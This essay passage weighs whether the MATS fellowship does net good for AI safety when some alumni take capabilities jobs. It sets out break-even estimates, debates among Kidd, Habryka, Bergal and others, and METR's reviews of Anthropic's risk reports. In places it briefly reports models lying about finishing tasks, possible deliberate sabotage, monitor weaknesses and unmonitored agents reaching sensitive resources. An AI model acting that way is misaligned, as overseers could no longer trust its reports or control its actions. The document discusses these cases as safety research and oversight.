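Kidd also argued that MATS could send some people into capabilities and still do more good than harm. He thought one more median MATS fellow working on safety mattered as much as five to ten more median capabilities researchers, because safety had more easy problems left to solve and most capabilities researchers did "pointless stuff like image generation". By his estimate, even if one to five fellows per cohort went into capabilities, which he considered very unlikely, they would do less harm than the other fellows did good.

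By March 2026 the estimate had grown. The forum commenter who gave the ratio of eight safety roles to one capabilities role, very probably Kidd, put the break-even point closer to one safety researcher for every 100 capabilities researchers, while in effect calling one for ten "not crazy". Kidd has published no calculation behind either estimate.

Another participant in that discussion illustrated the reasoning with made-up numbers. Suppose the world has 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and MATS adds 500 to each group. The capabilities workforce grows by 5% and the safety workforce by 50%, so the ratio of capabilities to safety researchers improves from 10:1 to 7:1. A third participant doubted that this growth would help. If companies always deploy systems slightly more consequential than their safety methods can handle, better methods would lead to bolder deployments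 and the danger would remain.

Both of Kidd's estimates are about the median capabilities researcher, and MATS alumni in capabilities roles may not be typical. Two of the three whose jobs MATS described in 2024 mentioned pretraining at Anthropic. Someone on that team probably advances frontier models more than the median researcher does, so one safety hire would offset fewer such researchers.

With eight safety hires for each capabilities hire, the program does more good than harm if the average safety hire does more than one-eighth as much good as one capabilities hire does harm.

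| Capabilities hires that one safety hire offsets, on average | Net effect of nine hires |
|---|---|
| 100 (the March 2026 comment) | +799 |
| 5 (the low end of Kidd's 2023 range) | +39 |
| 1 | +7 |
| 1/8 | 0 |
| 0 | −1 |
| −1 (a safety hire does as much harm as a capabilities hire) | −9 |

Even if the low end of Kidd's 2023 range overstated the value of a safety researcher by a factor of 40, MATS would still break even. The calculation credits MATS with all nine hires, which is too generous if some would have found safety jobs anyway. But if MATS caused only two of the eight safety hires and was fully responsible for the capabilities hire, each of those two would have to offset half a capabilities hire, which is still only a tenth of Kidd's lowest estimate.

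The result therefore depends much less on the exact ratio than on whether safety hires do good on average. If their work is useless, the program does net harm even though none of them does any. If some do harm, the average can fall below the one-eighth needed to break even while most are still helping. For example, if every safety hire either offsets one capabilities hire or does as much damage as one, more than nine in 16 must be helpful for the program to do net good.

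### Habryka's case against supplying the labs

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization behind the forum LessWrong, doubts that safety hires at the labs do good on average. Kidd's post *AI safety undervalues founders* called for faster growth in the field. Habryka replied in the comments in November 2025 that growth was "shoveling talent into" the frontier labs, and that safety researchers there come under pressure to understate how dangerous AI is and how hard it is to align.

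He also thought the labs' safety work had achieved very little. He considered Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model, about as likely to be safe when scaled up to superintelligence as anything Anthropic was building. He acknowledged that safety researchers had produced evidence of how hard alignment is, but believed that those working at labs had set back public understanding of that evidence.

Nobody can test the comparison with Kimi K2 directly, because nobody has scaled either company's models that far. Habryka also gave no examples in the exchange of a lab pressuring researchers. The mechanism is plausible, since people whose salary, colleagues and equity depend on a company have reasons to think well of it, but the exchange didn't settle how strongly this affects what lab researchers write.

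Kidd replied that Anthropic's safety work had some value. He wanted more people working on safeguards for the most dangerous future models, at Anthropic and at the developer of Kimi. He said the aim was to lower the "alignment tax", the extra resources needed to build a safe system instead of an unsafe one. Lowering it gives a company in a race less reason to skip safety.

By his count, the AI safety community had also produced about 150 organizations outside the labs that promote safety, but only two startups that sell training data or environments to AI developers. About 10% of MATS alumni have founded something, though he expected most of them had wanted to before they came. The best-known example is Marius Hobbhahn, who did MATS in early 2023, concluded that nobody was testing models for deceptive alignment (a model behaving well only to hide its real goals), and founded Apollo Research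 to do it. Counting only lab hires leaves Apollo and its employees out of MATS's impact.

### Whether the hiring pipeline selects the wrong people

Habryka also argued that if MATS treats itself as a hiring pipeline, it will come under great pressure to select and produce the staff the largest employers want, who are skilled in machine learning but may care little about catastrophe.

Kidd answered that MATS had become more selective about mentors as well as fellows. It accepted every mentor who applied in summer 2022 but only 27% for the winter 2026 program. Fellows' coding test scores and their ratings from mentors had also risen. This didn't reassure Habryka, who argued that a program leading to prestigious, well-paid jobs will attract more applicants who are good at looking suitable, so he would expect its acceptance rate to fall. He guessed that ratings had gone up because more mentors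 now wanted only machine-learning skill.

Kidd, who welcomed this shift in what mentors wanted, said that most of the technical mentors Habryka rated highly seemed to think fellows could learn strategy on the job. Habryka accepted that people can often learn research judgment at work, but he was pessimistic about recruiting people who don't already care deeply about existential risk. Kidd expected some movement back toward Habryka's view, because mentors might start to value an understanding of AI safety strategy again as AI takes over more of the coding and experiments.

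Lermen's account falls between the two. He called Habryka's claim that half of recent fellows couldn't explain existential risk from AI "sadly somewhat true", because he had met people in the 2025 cohort who seemed never to have thought about it. But he believed most fellows were very concerned. When he polled his cohort, a significant minority had pre-ordered Eliezer Yudkowsky's book on the danger of superintelligence. He guessed quality had slipped slightly since 2023, though the earlier cohort also had more very weak fellows. This is one person's impression, but few others have attended two MATS programs two years apart.

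Lermen suggested that MATS state the possibility of human extinction plainly on its website, which might deter people who mainly wanted a line on their résumé before applying to a lab. Other participants disagreed about whether this would help. One argued that people can build excellent tools for alignment research without believing in existential risk. The reply was that such people will probably take the highest-paid job they can get, which won't be building those tools. Curiosity and pride in good work could keep them in safety, but a capabilities team can offer both too.

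This disagreement is about what happens after the fellowship, when MATS no longer has control over the fellow. A strong engineer with little interest in safety may do very good work under a safety mentor for three months. It is harder to predict whether that engineer will later turn down a pretraining job, and mentors' ratings of the research don't measure this.

### When recruitment backfires

A former recruiter for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early AI safety organization, gave an example in the same comments. From 2018 to 2020, the recruiter helped at workshops meant to bring people into AI safety. The workshops most clearly affected one participant, who started out uninterested in the subject and decided by the end to work on it. A few months later, that participant left a job outside machine learning to do capabilities work at OpenAI, and was still doing it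 in 2025. The recruiter believed the workshops had probably helped overall, but concluded that anyone trying to redirect careers should be fairly paranoid about the result.

Kidd said he felt better about MATS because, by his estimate, only about 2% of alumni worked on capabilities at frontier labs and very few worked at OpenAI in any role. Another 22% worked on AI safety at for-profit companies. He first described this group as working at frontier labs, then corrected himself because it also includes people at startups.

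These estimates imply that at most roughly 22% of alumni had safety jobs at frontier labs in late 2025, a ceiling that MATS's survey reports don't provide. Adding capabilities staff raises the figure to 24%, not counting lab employees in other kinds of work. The labs therefore had no more than about 11 safety hires for each capabilities hire, so each safety hire would have to offset at least one-eleventh of the effect of a capabilities hire for the lab placements to break even.

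The 2% figure is hard to reconcile with the eight-to-one ratio that appeared four months later. If 80% of alumni worked in safety and 2% in capabilities, the ratio would be 40 to one. The later figure may count capabilities jobs outside the frontier labs or use newer data.

Kidd conceded that MATS could make the same kind of mistake despite the label "safety". When MIRI ran those workshops, safety researchers didn't yet regard OpenAI as a bad place to work. He accepted that they might later think the same of some companies MATS alumni join today.

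### Whether capacity building should answer for the labs

In the March 2026 discussion, one participant extended this worry to the whole history of the field. Loosely speaking, efforts to interest people in existential risk led to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The participant argued that if capacity building is held responsible for the labs, it has probably done much more harm than good, though it wasn't clear that it should be held responsible.

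Asya Bergal, who works on Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team, replied that anyone who blames capacity building for the labs should also credit it with the broader movement to prevent AI catastrophes. She expected that the world would be worse off without that movement, and she doubted that a slower start would have given people much time for useful preparation. AI also attracts so much money and interest now that a training program started today can speed it up far less than the early efforts did.

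Bergal said her reasons were close to Habryka's. Habryka thought it plausible, but not obvious, that capacity building had been strongly harmful once the labs were counted, because a long public record of altruistic concern about AI is valuable too. He objected to particular kinds of capacity building. As a short test, he asked whether a program puts people where their incentives favor building more powerful AI, or where their main incentive is to help others understand what is happening. A safety job at Anthropic could fail that test even if the person's own project is useful.

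Bergal sees lab safety jobs more favorably. When she collected stories of people doing high-impact work, she included safety researchers at Google DeepMind and OpenAI. But she also thinks many marginal hires at the larger safety organizations, including Anthropic's safety teams, could found a top capacity-building organization or help set its strategy early on, and would have more impact doing so.

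She admits she has no rigorous way to compare the two kinds of work, and her own team funds capacity building. When she put the claim to Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, he said he didn't know how many of these people had the ability, but that those who did should strongly consider it. Her argument would lower the value of a lab placement without making it negative. It also applies to jobs at METR, RAND and Redwood, so it isn't a reason to prefer nonprofits in general to labs.

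Donations to MATS could also have funded other AI safety work. A commenter on Kidd's post said a skeptic might see MATS as a program that recruits and trains machine-learning talent for the labs at the expense of donors with limited funds for AI safety. Even if the resulting jobs do some good, it is unclear why charity should pay for the recruiting when the employers are extremely rich. Kidd liked the comment. He said that to avoid simply following the labs' priorities, MATS picks some mentors for diversity, puts people who disagree on the mentor selection committee, and requires everyone to declare conflicts of interest.

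In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, Frazier (2026) raised a similar concern about universities. As professors and students leave for the labs, society may lose the expertise it needs to govern what the labs build. The same concern applies on a smaller scale when a MATS fellow chooses Anthropic's safety team over an outside evaluator, because both do safety work but only the evaluator is independent of Anthropic.

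### The defense from inside the labs

Joe Carlsmith had studied AI risk at Open Philanthropy for almost seven years when he left for Anthropic in November 2025. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explained that he would help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's model, and the written principles that guide it. He was quite uncertain, but thought this might be the most useful thing he could do about AI risk. He still took the danger of catastrophe seriously and supported restraint in building more powerful systems.

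He shared the post with Anthropic's communications staff before publishing it, and wrote that he was speaking only for himself. This shows how an employer can see a researcher's views about it before the public does, which is a mild version of what worries Habryka. It is not evidence that anyone softened the post.

Holden Karnofsky, who also went from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic, has defended working there by arguing that the company's withdrawal wouldn't slow the race. He argued that many competitors don't believe in the risks or don't want to slow down, and would be delighted to see Anthropic leave. By staying at the frontier, a safety-minded company can develop cheap, practical protections that others might adopt. On this view, much of the value of a safety hire depends on whether other companies copy the work.

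A commenter on Kidd's post gave a more technical account of how everyday safety work could help. Current models often lie about whether they finished a task, or write insecure code by mistake. When a developer catches a model doing this, they can't tell whether it is an ordinary failure or deliberate sabotage. If training removes most of the ordinary failures, any that remain are more suspicious, and the developer can set monitoring software to raise the alarm more readily. The commenter thought it more likely than not that such methods, done well, would produce trustworthy AI systems more capable than people, which could then help align their successors.

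The same commenter saw a drawback in safer products, which make AI companies look more competent and less reckless than they are. Someone, evidently Habryka, replied with a warning that most training environments sold as safety work would simply make models more useful. He gave the example of an exercise in navigating Wikipedia that its makers might promote as a way to reduce hallucinations. Anthropic's own fellowship now includes both safety projects and projects to make models more useful.

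In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, posted in November 2026, Nate Soares of MIRI (So8res, 2026) criticized the argument that a company may build dangerous technology because it will do so more safely than its rivals. He was not confident whether this is moral in the present circumstances, but he argued that anyone who does it must also do everything possible to change those circumstances, and that Anthropic's leaders were not doing so. His criticism matters to staff too. If Karnofsky's defense depends on Anthropic using its position to make the whole industry safer, a safety hire is worth less when the company uses that position badly.

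In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) identified much of what divides the two sides. He called Anthropic's safety culture relatively strong but still inadequate. He thought the company could plausibly succeed if AI safety mainly requires competent people who care about it. If the problem is much harder, more good staff using the same approach won't be enough.

### What outside reviewers found at Anthropic

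Anthropic's risk reports let outsiders examine what its safety work has achieved. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), the company argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities or severe unnoticed misalignment, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the damage from many kinds of misbehavior. Safety staff do much of the work behind these claims, including testing models and building the monitors.

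In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low. But they credited this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

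This counts against any claim that safety staff are the main reason Anthropic's models haven't caused a catastrophe. Their work could still be useful, because research done now might matter more for later models or at other companies. Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight. They relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company had the right to veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to the company's comments.

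One of the three reviewers, Tim Hua, was a MATS fellow in 2025, and Lermen had named him as the kind of person MATS should look for. His work at METR shows that an alumnus can influence how a lab manages risk without joining it. But the reviewers needed a detailed report from inside the company, so safety jobs inside and outside labs are partly complementary.

The report also bears on Habryka's claim that labs press their researchers to understate risk, since Anthropic's staff can evidently put embarrassing facts on record. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary from a cybersecurity perspective, Anthropic raised its own rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" and disclosed a gap in one of its safety classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses other incidents, including one in which unmonitored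 AI agents had access to sensitive resources.

They may still be too optimistic about what those facts mean. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report didn't adequately support its conclusion that AI automating research and development posed very low risk. In November, with much greater access to private data, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. As models improve, their limited capabilities will offer less protection, and Anthropic will have to rely more on the safeguards and alignment training that its safety teams are meant to provide.
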